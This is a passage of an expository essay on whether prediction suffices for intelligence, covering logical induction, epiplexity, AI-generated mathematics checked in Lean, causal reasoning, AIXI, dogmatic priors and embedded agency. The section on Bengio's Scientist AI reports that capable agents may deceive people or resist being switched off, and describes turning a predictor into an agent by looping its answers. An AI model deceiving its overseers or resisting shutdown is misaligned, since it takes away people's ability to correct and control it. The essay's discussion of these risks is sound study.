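Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a way to make such estimates that a computer could carry out. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. Each day the reasoner publishes a new list of prices. A separate deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign good prices to statements before their proofs appear.

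Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a program that, on day n, produces a rule for turning the prices so far into an order. If the rule gives "buy three shares of A and sell two of B", and the prices are 40 and 30 cents, the trader pays 60 cents. Traders have to satisfy two conditions:

- The time a trader takes to produce its rule on day n may grow only polynomially, for instance in proportion to n² or n³.
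- The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't buy a hundred shares at every price below 50 cents and sell a hundred at every price from 50 cents up. It may change from buying to selling over a very narrow range of prices, but somewhere in that range it must do neither.

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which unproved statements are true. Each day, we calculate what the trader's shares and cash would be worth under every way of calling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never show a loss greater than some fixed amount, say $100, but have no upper limit over time. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

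This condition guarantees that a logical inductor learns patterns among theorems faster than the deductive process can prove them. Suppose a slow program prints only even numbers. Each statement of the form "the program's nth output is even" has a proof, but the proof takes far longer than n days to appear. If the price of the nth statement on day n kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time, without end, and never risk more than 90 cents. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must eventually stay at or above 90 cents. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

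The criterion also leads to sensible probabilities for digits that are too hard to calculate in time. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for every large n. A thousand shares, each on a different digit, would cost $50 and pay about $100 if about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who bought a few shares at a time, and waited for earlier bets to pay before making new ones, would have limited risk and unlimited profit. Selling would work equally well if the price stayed at 20 cents. So the price must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient trader can predict the digits better. This corresponds to a probability of 1/10, which a coherent Bayesian could not assign to any of these claims.

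Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other results from the criterion. For example, in the limit of infinite time, the prices obey the laws of probability and give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives it. This is consistent with Putnam's proof because a program can calculate each day's prices but not their limit.

### How the algorithm works and what it costs

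The algorithm builds on a method for protecting itself against any one trader. Suppose the trader deals in a single statement. If the trader buys when the price is low and sells when it is high, then at some price in between it does neither, because its trades vary continuously with the price. The algorithm sets that price. If the trader buys at every price, the algorithm charges $1, and the trader can't profit because a share never pays more than that. When the trader deals in many statements, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm tries combinations of fractions as prices until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain that day to a tiny amount. It halves this limit every day, so the trader's total gain stays below a fixed sum.

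There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm merges them into one fund. On day n, the fund includes the first n traders on a list. It blocks any trade that might lose a trader more than its budget. Traders later on the list also get smaller stakes, which keeps the fund's total risk finite. If some trader could exploit the market, its share of the fund would bring the fund unlimited profits too. But the algorithm sets prices that limit the fund's profit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

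This proof shows what is possible in principle, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". One reason is that it has to search for prices. With only 20 statements priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations to try, and the number of statements grows from day to day. The guarantees are also mostly about the long run. If the trader that exploits a pattern is the billionth on the list, it has no influence on prices until day one billion, when each day's calculation is extremely long. The algorithm also keeps pricing everything and cannot concentrate its computation on one question, as a mathematician can when she needs to know a particular fact by Friday.

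A stricter limit on the traders' time would give a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the same work, presents logical induction as a partial solution to the problem.

### A victory for induction, or a departure from Bayes?

Logical induction gives defenders of induction a proof they previously lacked, that a reasoner can learn about mathematics by prediction. The inductor learns which kinds of statement tend to be true from a stream of theorems that it does not prove itself, much as a forecaster learns about weather. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as "Solomonoff-style", and it closely resembles Solomonoff induction. The fund of traders corresponds to the mixture of hypotheses, and the traders' stakes correspond to the prior weights.

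But a logical inductor doesn't start with a prior and condition on data. On a given day its prices may contradict one another, with a statement at 60 cents and its negation at 50, and they improve partly because the algorithm has done more calculation. A fixed prior that obeys the laws of probability can't behave like this, because it already gives every theorem a probability of 1. The inductor also meets a weaker standard than a coherent Bayesian, against whom no bookmaker can guarantee a profit. Many bookmakers can win money from an inductor, but no efficient one can win unlimited amounts at limited risk.

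A logical inductor may not even generalise from individual cases to a universal statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a logical inductor will eventually receive a proof for each of these numbers, but its price for the conjecture as a whole need not approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this is unavoidable, because no computable method whose beliefs become logically consistent in the limit can also become certain of every true statement of this form.

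The deductive process that supplies the theorems is separate from the inductor, and the criterion takes it as given. Some deduction can also happen inside the inductor, because the traders are programs. One trader might calculate digits of π whenever it has time, and the market would reward it. But the algorithm obtains this trader only by listing every possible program, the same hopeless search that would have been needed to find general relativity. Logical induction therefore supports the idea that a learner can acquire mathematical judgement through prediction, but it counts against the ideal Bayesian predictor as a model of how the learner does so.

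### What a limited predictor can learn from data

Limits on computation also affect how much information data contain. Consider a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the program and a 256-bit seed together take up 10,000 bits and the output is a billion bits long. By the loss bound, the ideal predictor loses at most about 10,000 bits on the whole output. A predictor with realistic computing time will lose about one bit on every symbol, or a billion bits in all, if the generator is secure. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, though no one has proved it.

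In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to argue that the standard measures of information don't suit real learners. These include Claude Shannon's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome, and Kolmogorov complexity. By either measure, running a fixed program on some data can't add a significant amount of information. Yet DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. The resulting network is large, but the rules of chess and the training method are both short, so these measures would imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is a strange conclusion.

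Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information relative to an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. Among the models the observer has time to run, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the length of the model and the loss that remains when it predicts the data. They call the length of this model epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it is meant to capture the structure the observer can learn. They call the remaining loss time-bounded entropy, which captures whatever looks random to that observer.

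A file of randomly generated passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A page that repeats one line has little of either. Photographs of animals have a lot of epiplexity, but if we shuffle their pixels, nearly everything left is entropy. To estimate roughly how much a neural network has learned, Finzi and colleagues suggest measuring the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per symbol to 0.6 over a million symbols, that area is 200,000 bits.

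The order of the data also affects how well a limited predictor does. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recover them from their product. A limited predictor that sees the primes first can then predict their product exactly. If it sees the product first, it has to treat much of the first prime as random, which adds hundreds of bits to its total loss when each prime is a thousand bits long. The ideal predictor has unlimited computation and can factor the product, so the order makes almost no difference to its total loss.

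Conway's Game of Life shows how limited computation can create a need for concepts. It is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. An observer with unlimited time can predict any future grid by applying this short rule. An observer with less time does better to learn that certain small patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and to track them as objects, although gliders are not part of the rule. So a limited predictor may need concepts that the ideal predictor could do without, even when both see the same data. This supports Hutter's view that concepts emerge from prediction, but here they emerge because computing time is limited, and his ideal predictor has no such limit.

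Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, describes a simulator that generates artificial financial crises by fixed rules. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if it receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. The model also needs enough time to use the code. AlphaZero, for example, had the complete rules of chess and still had a great deal to learn. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, not whether that structure will be useful for a particular task.

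On this account, a proof can be informative even though its conclusion was already implicit in the axioms. A short program can list every theorem of arithmetic, so the whole list has low Kolmogorov complexity. But the program may not reach the theorem a mathematician needs within her lifetime.

### Machine proofs and the programs that check them

Recent AI mathematics tests whether systems trained largely by prediction can do deduction. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which computing tasks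 are hard even to approximate.

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, but many others don't. Outside mathematicians have not yet confirmed the major claims. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative, quoted by Retraction Watch, who said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

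An earlier, smaller release had stronger support. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

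Lean applies fixed rules of logic rather than making predictions, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows. This matters because small risks of error add up over a long proof. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, a thousand-step proof has only a 37% chance of being correct. Three separate attempts have a 75% chance of including at least one correct proof, but nobody would know which to trust without a checker. Lean can check each attempt, so the model can keep generating proofs until one passes.

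A checker also has limits. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean wrongly, for example by leaving out a difficult case, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. They may also struggle to understand it. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

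The results with complete Lean proofs are good evidence that a system built on prediction can find long deductions, although reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful answers, may be partly responsible. The model needs a checker, but so do mathematicians, who make sign errors and rely on referees. In both cases, reliability comes from combining a fallible source of proofs with a procedure that tests them by deduction.

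## Causes, choices and goals

A system that forecasts perfectly and proves theorems still needs a goal and knowledge of what each act would cause before it can choose what to do. If the chance of rain is 30%, whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet and how much one minds carrying the umbrella. It also depends on what carrying the umbrella would change, and a record of which events occur together can be a poor guide to that. It rains more often on days when many people carry umbrellas, so someone who sees umbrellas outside should raise their forecast of rain, but leaving one's own umbrella at home won't prevent rain.

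### Watching a pick and making one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show with a small game how a good predictor can go wrong when it starts to act. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A predictor watches many games without ever seeing where the prize is beforehand. When the expert opens box A, the predictor applies Bayes' rule:

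P(prize in A | expert opens A) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

This is correct, because an expert opens A only if the prize is there.

Now the predictor takes the expert's place. It assigns probability 1/2 to each box being the expert's pick, so it chooses at random and picks A. If it adds this pick to its record like any other symbol, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in A. If it had picked B, it would have been just as certain of B. The correct probability is still 1/2, since a random pick gives no information about where the prize is.

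The expert's pick was evidence because the position of the prize caused it. When the predictor picks, that causal link is missing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(prize in A | open A) is the probability after observing that someone opened A, and P(prize in A | do(open A)) is the probability when someone sets the pick from outside, which he calls an intervention. To calculate the second, we leave out the factor for how likely the expert was to open A, so the prior stays at 1/2.

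In a longer game, the mistake can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A failure is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third. But if the model treats its own pick as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a failed try. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its picks as observations, but ended up mostly playing the best one in all three when it treated them as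 interventions.

The problem disappears if the predictor sees everything the expert saw, and it is small if the observations nearly reveal that information. Otherwise, one can train the model with an expert present who says at each step what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, while its own choice is recorded only as an action it took. Ortega and colleagues had no general way to do this from recorded demonstrations alone, because a recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after a different choice.

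They also warn against turning a predictor into an agent by assuming that the goal has been reached and copying whatever act the predictor then forecasts. Someone who became rich on the night of a lottery draw very probably bought a ticket, but buying a ticket is still a bad way to get rich. The method misses this because assuming success means assuming that the ticket matches numbers nobody has drawn yet.

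### What watching alone can't settle

Pearl arranges questions about causes in a three-level hierarchy. The lowest level contains questions about observation, such as how likely a patient who takes a drug is to recover. The middle level contains questions about intervention, such as how likely a patient would be to recover if we gave them the drug. The top level contains counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

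*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which implies that the answers to every question at the lowest level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. For example, two lamps might each be on half the time and be in the same state 90% of the time. Three mechanisms would produce exactly this record.

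| Mechanism | Chance that the right lamp is on when the left one is seen on | Chance that it is on when someone switches the left one on |
|---|---|---|
| The left lamp controls the right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The right lamp controls the left | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden switch controls both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If nobody ever touches the lamps, no record can be evidence for one mechanism over another. The ideal predictor's forecast of what would happen if someone touched the left lamp therefore depends on its prior.

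Defenders of induction can reasonably reply that the data should include acts. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide when to switch the left lamp on, and the predictor receives a record of each act and its result. Because the coin has no connection with the lamps, the predictor should now expect the same result whether it observes the act or intervenes itself. If the left lamp does control the right, each trial provides about half a bit of evidence on average, and after twenty trials the odds against either rival hypothesis will typically be over a thousand to one. The predictor has then learned a cause by ordinary conditioning. In the game with the boxes, it could have learned the correct probability of 1/2 from a record of picks by people who didn't know where the prize was, if the record distinguished them from the experts.

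Pearl's hierarchy therefore limits what anyone can learn from observation alone, including a person who only watched the lamps. Somebody has to intervene to learn more, and a predictor that only receives data depends on others to do so.

### What capable agents must know

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with enough changes in its surroundings, even if it is trained directly to act well. They consider agents that can do well without further training after someone intervenes on the environment, once they know what the intervention was. If an agent makes the best decision after every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to identify the causal structure of everything that affects its success, including variables it never sees.

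The lamps can illustrate the method of proof. Suppose an agent bets on whether the right lamp is on. We tell it that someone has switched the left lamp on, and that with probability q someone has also switched the right lamp off. If the agent bets as though the left lamp controls the right, it will bet on "on" until q reaches 4/9, where 0.9 × (1 − q) falls to 1/2. If it bets as though the left lamp has no effect, it will bet on "off" for any q above zero. We can tell which it does by raising q and noting when the bet changes, without looking inside the agent.

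Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients, so to judge who is most at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. If an agent makes slightly worse decisions than the best possible ones, the causal model we can recover from it is slightly wrong and may leave out weak causal links. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome in question, such as diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

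A later result concerns new goals instead of new surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then fetch the part, then repair the machine". Its success rate is never less than a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. They prove that one can calculate from the agent's choices how probable each result of each act is. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

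√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 steps. For a result with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent is equally competent at goals with up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. The proof uses either-or goals. A robot might have to make a door stick either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, and its choice shows which it treats as more likely.

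An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model, and its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. It needs the model only when it plans several steps ahead. An agent also needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new surroundings. To plan for new goals with the lamps left as they are, it only has to know how its acts affect the pair of lamps, not which lamp controls the other.

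The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the conclusion holds without that assumption. Richens and colleagues show that the information in a world model is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent consults it when planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that one can regard even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

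These theorems mostly support the inductivist. They imply that any flexible agent must have the information in a predictive model of its environment. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any stated objective. But this result applies to a model of what actions cause, and it takes the objective as given.

### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI combines the Solomonoff mixture with a goal. At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are now environments. An environment ν gives a probability to each sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions the agent might take. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the mixture is

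ξ(e₁…eₜ ∥ a₁…aₜ) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ∥ a₁…aₜ),

where w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The double bar means that the actions are inputs. No hypothesis gives them a probability, so the agent never treats its own picks as evidence, and it avoids the mistake with the boxes.

A policy π is a rule that specifies an action after every possible history. Its value in an environment ν is the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

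V(π, ν) = the expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γₜ is the importance of step t. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

AIXI = the π that maximises V(π, ξ).

A simple example has two buttons and two equally probable environments. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B always gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent with a single press should choose A, because B gives only 0.5 on average. With ten presses that all count equally, pressing A every time gives a total of 6. Trying B once and then staying with the better button gives 10 in the first environment and 5.4 in the second, an average of 7.7, so the agent tries B first. It gathers information when it expects this to increase its total reward, without a separate rule for curiosity.

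To get from the predictor to this agent, Hutter had to separate actions from observations, supply a reward, decide how much later rewards count, and add a search through all policies for the best one. The search is easy to define, but a limited agent lacks the ideal agent's unlimited time to carry it out. Choosing between two buttons ten times allows 1,024 sequences, and each further press doubles the number. Nothing in the mixture determines the reward, so the same forecasts would serve an agent that tried to get as little reward as possible.

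### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence becomes a formula with the same ingredients:

Υ(π) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν).

A policy's intelligence is its average success across all environments in the class, with more weight on the simple ones. This average equals the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest score by definition, as long as the agent and the measure use the same universal machine.

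Leike and Hutter point out that the lowest score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises reward. Scoring that badly takes as much knowledge and calculation as scoring well. The two agents differ only in what they pursue, so it seems odd to call one the least intelligent agent possible. The score is better understood as a measure of success at a particular task, collecting reward.

It also doesn't measure how an agent succeeds. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, so that the first ten steps carry 99.9% of the weight. A table listing AIXI's action for every possible history of up to ten steps, followed by any fixed action afterwards, would score within 0.001 of AIXI. The table would be enormous, and working out its entries would take all of AIXI's intelligence, but an agent using it would only look up answers. Chollet ties intelligence to learning new skills efficiently,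 and on that view the table would have almost none.

### Priors that an agent never outgrows

A poor choice of universal machine causes a passive predictor limited extra loss, and its forecasts still converge if a computable process produces the data. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such protection. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make the agent follow almost any policy.

Suppose we want an agent that always presses button A. We define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent presses A. The first time it presses anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. We then form a new mixture with a weight of 1/2 on the hell environment and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. Every environment that had a positive weight before still has one, so the new prior is as universal as the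 old one.

While the agent keeps pressing A, the hell environment and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights stay at 10 to 1. Pressing B would bring no reward with probability 10/11, and at most 1 per step with probability 1/11, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09 per step. If A has been giving 0.6 per step, the agent will keep pressing A forever, even if B would have given 1 every time. It would try something else only if it came to expect less than about 0.1 per step from A.

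By contrast, t arrives whatever the gruesome machine predicts, and a green emerald then corrects it. The dogmatic agent is wrong about what would happen if it pressed B, and it never presses B. Such an agent can learn to forecast the results of its own actions perfectly, as Hutter proved AIXI does, but this doesn't correct its mistake if the evidence it needs would come only from an action it avoids.

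Requiring the universal machine to be similar to an ordinary one doesn't exclude such priors. With ε at 0.1, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can simulate the original machine with only 4 extra bits, and if the policy is simple, the translation in the other direction can be short too. A 4-bit difference adds at most 4 bits to a passive predictor's total loss over all time, but in the button example it makes the agent lose 0.4 at every press.

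The problem also affects the measure of intelligence. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal machine defines a measure on which that policy scores close to the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on the measure defined by an ordinary machine. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each policy some environment rewards its choices and punishes the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine.

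Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. This weakens a possible defence, that nobody would build an agent with such a strange prior. People can get stuck in a similar way. Someone raised to believe that leaving the village brings disaster may never leave, and so never find out whether it does. Seeing neighbours return safely might change their mind, but it wouldn't change the dogmatic agent's, because its hypothesis predicts disaster only if the agent itself deviates from its policy. People are better off mainly because they expect what happens to others to apply to them too, and that expectation is part of their prior.

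### What exploration repairs

The obvious repair is to make the agent try actions that it doesn't expect to be rewarding. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds this kind of exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every environment in the class, and with any universal machine, the average gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero, so a dogmatic prior can only delay BayesExp. Leike and Hutter describe this guarantee about the average gap as the only one left that is neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. No agent can guarantee that the gap itself, and not just its average, shrinks to zero.

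BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own forecasts, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In the example, it will eventually press B despite expecting to lose everything. Pressing B is right if the hell environment isn't real, but an agent that tests every such warning will eventually test one that is true. Ending up trapped this way doesn't violate the guarantee, which compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current situation, and no agent could do better once trapped there.

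Exploration is much safer where the agent can undo its mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. An ordinary Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible in these environments without any added exploration. In other environments, neither the mixture nor the guarantee determines how much danger the agent should accept in order to learn.

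With a bad prior, an agent that always picks the action with the best forecast can stay incompetent forever, even if it correctly forecasts everything it sees. This weakens the version of the sufficiency claim in which induction supplies everything except a goal and a rule for choosing actions. Its defender has to add either a good prior or a rule for exploring that accounts for the danger, and finding such a rule is still an open problem.

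### A predictor deliberately without goals

Some researchers would prefer to build AI without a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that very capable agents may deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it.

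The design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data and weights them by Bayes' rule, with a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the theory, as Solomonoff's does. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action would do harm, the answer is a 50% chance of harm, and a guardrail can block the action if that chance exceeds a limit people have set. The theories also have to explain why people say what they say. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" is evidence that someone wrote it, and its truth is only one possible reason they did.

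Neural networks would have to approximate these calculations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in narrow fields. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world. It couldn't get stuck by avoiding actions that seemed dangerous, but it would rely on people to do the experiments that might correct it.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, which they describe as acquiring and using knowledge; affordances, which are the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness. Their Scientist AI would have intelligence, very limited affordances and no goal-directedness. By their description of intelligence, it could be generally intelligent. It has no score on the Legg–Hutter measure unless someone treats its answers as actions, and it would then score well only in environments where accurate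 answers earned rewards.

Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can understand everything but cannot move. The example is convincing, but such a person still wants things. A closer comparison would be a consultant who answers every question correctly, including which treatment is most likely to cure a patient, but never asks a question and has no preference about what happens next. It would be hard to deny that she is intelligent, and most of what we would admire in her is how well she predicts what follows from what.

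A Scientist AI might also be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do, carry out the answers, and report the results back to it. A short program could do this, which supports Hutter's view that choosing is easy once the hard part, knowing the consequences, is done.

The consultant still could not decide what is worth finding out. Bengio and colleagues say that a Scientist AI could help to design experiments, and a predictor can calculate how much it expects to learn from each one. If two equally probable theories predict opposite results, the experiment would provide one bit of information, and if they predict the same result, it would provide none. But counting the grains of sand on a beach would also provide many bits. Someone has to care about the answer to prefer an experiment on malaria to one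 on sand, and in this design that would be the people who use the system.

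## A predictor inside the world it predicts

The ideal predictor receives symbols from outside and plays no part in producing them. AIXI also sends actions back, but nothing in its environment can alter the calculation that chooses those actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating the player. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

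A real reasoner is part of the world. A robot thinks with chips that can overheat, lose data or receive new software, and a person thinks with a brain that a fever can disturb. Wyeth and Hutter agree that a general intelligence would presumably need to know this about itself. This is a significant concession because Hutter designed AIXI.

### What an outside observer leaves out

Suppose AIXI controls a robot and considers dropping an anvil on the computer that does its thinking. Under most of its hypotheses, percepts keep arriving after the anvil lands. Other hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so the agent gives some probability to its percepts ending. But it can never confirm this directly, because once its percepts end, it can't condition on anything.

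People haven't experienced their own deaths either. They learn about death from what happens to others, and the robot could watch anvils destroy other robots. To apply the lesson to itself, it needs a hypothesis under which its own percepts depend on a computer like theirs. A designer could choose a universal machine that gives such a hypothesis a short program, so this seems to be another case where the agent needs a good prior that the theory doesn't supply.

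AIXI can also represent some kinds of damage as a loss of control. If new software will make the robot drop whatever it is holding at noon, a hypothesis can include that the arm will ignore AIXI's commands from then on. Changes in the quality of the agent's own thinking are harder to represent. A faster processor would be very valuable to a real robot because the robot would make better decisions afterwards. But AIXI's plans already assume that all its later decisions will be the best possible, so it would see no benefit in the processor.

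In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant accept that AIXI is informative about one part of real agency, approximate conditioning with a good enough set of hypotheses. They argue that an agent inside its world also faces problems of a different kind, including self-reference, which arises as soon as the world contains someone else trying to predict the agent.

### Two ideal agents play matching pennies

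In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and its opponent wins if they differ. Suppose both are ideal Bayesian agents that try only to win the current round. The matcher shows the side it thinks its opponent is more likely to show, and the opponent shows the side it thinks the matcher is less likely to show.

Each agent's hypotheses cover every opponent that a program could imitate. But both agents choose actions using forecasts that no program can compute, so neither agent is covered by the other's hypotheses. The theorem that forecasts become correct therefore doesn't apply to either agent.

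At least one of the two players must keep failing to predict the other, no matter how long they play. If, from some round on, each always gave the other's actual choice a probability above 1/2, both would win every round, which is impossible.

A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the policies the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if the players in a repeated game all have such priors, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents who use that class as their set of hypotheses.

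Small classes with this property exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. If an agent assumes that its opponent follows one of these policies, its own best policy is also in the class. But if the class also includes "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the agent's best policy. The paper describes this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts.

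### Reflective oracles

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints a 1 greater than p?" The program may toss coins and may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. It also has some freedom when the program might never print anything.

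A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle's freedom to answer at random prevents a contradiction.

| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the program prints a 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always "no" |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | always "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any answer |
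| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |

Only the row with 0.5 is consistent, so the oracle must answer this question by tossing a fair coin. Putnam's opposing program defeated every computable predictor in the same way, by doing the opposite of its forecast, but here the forecast of 0.5 is correct.

The oracle also resolves matching pennies. Suppose the matcher asks whether its opponent is more likely to show heads, and the opponent asks the same about the matcher. If the opponent were more likely to show heads, the matcher would always show heads, and the opponent would then always show tails, which is a contradiction. Every other uneven probability leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed that such oracles are closely connected to Nash equilibria in *Reflective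 Oracles* (2015).

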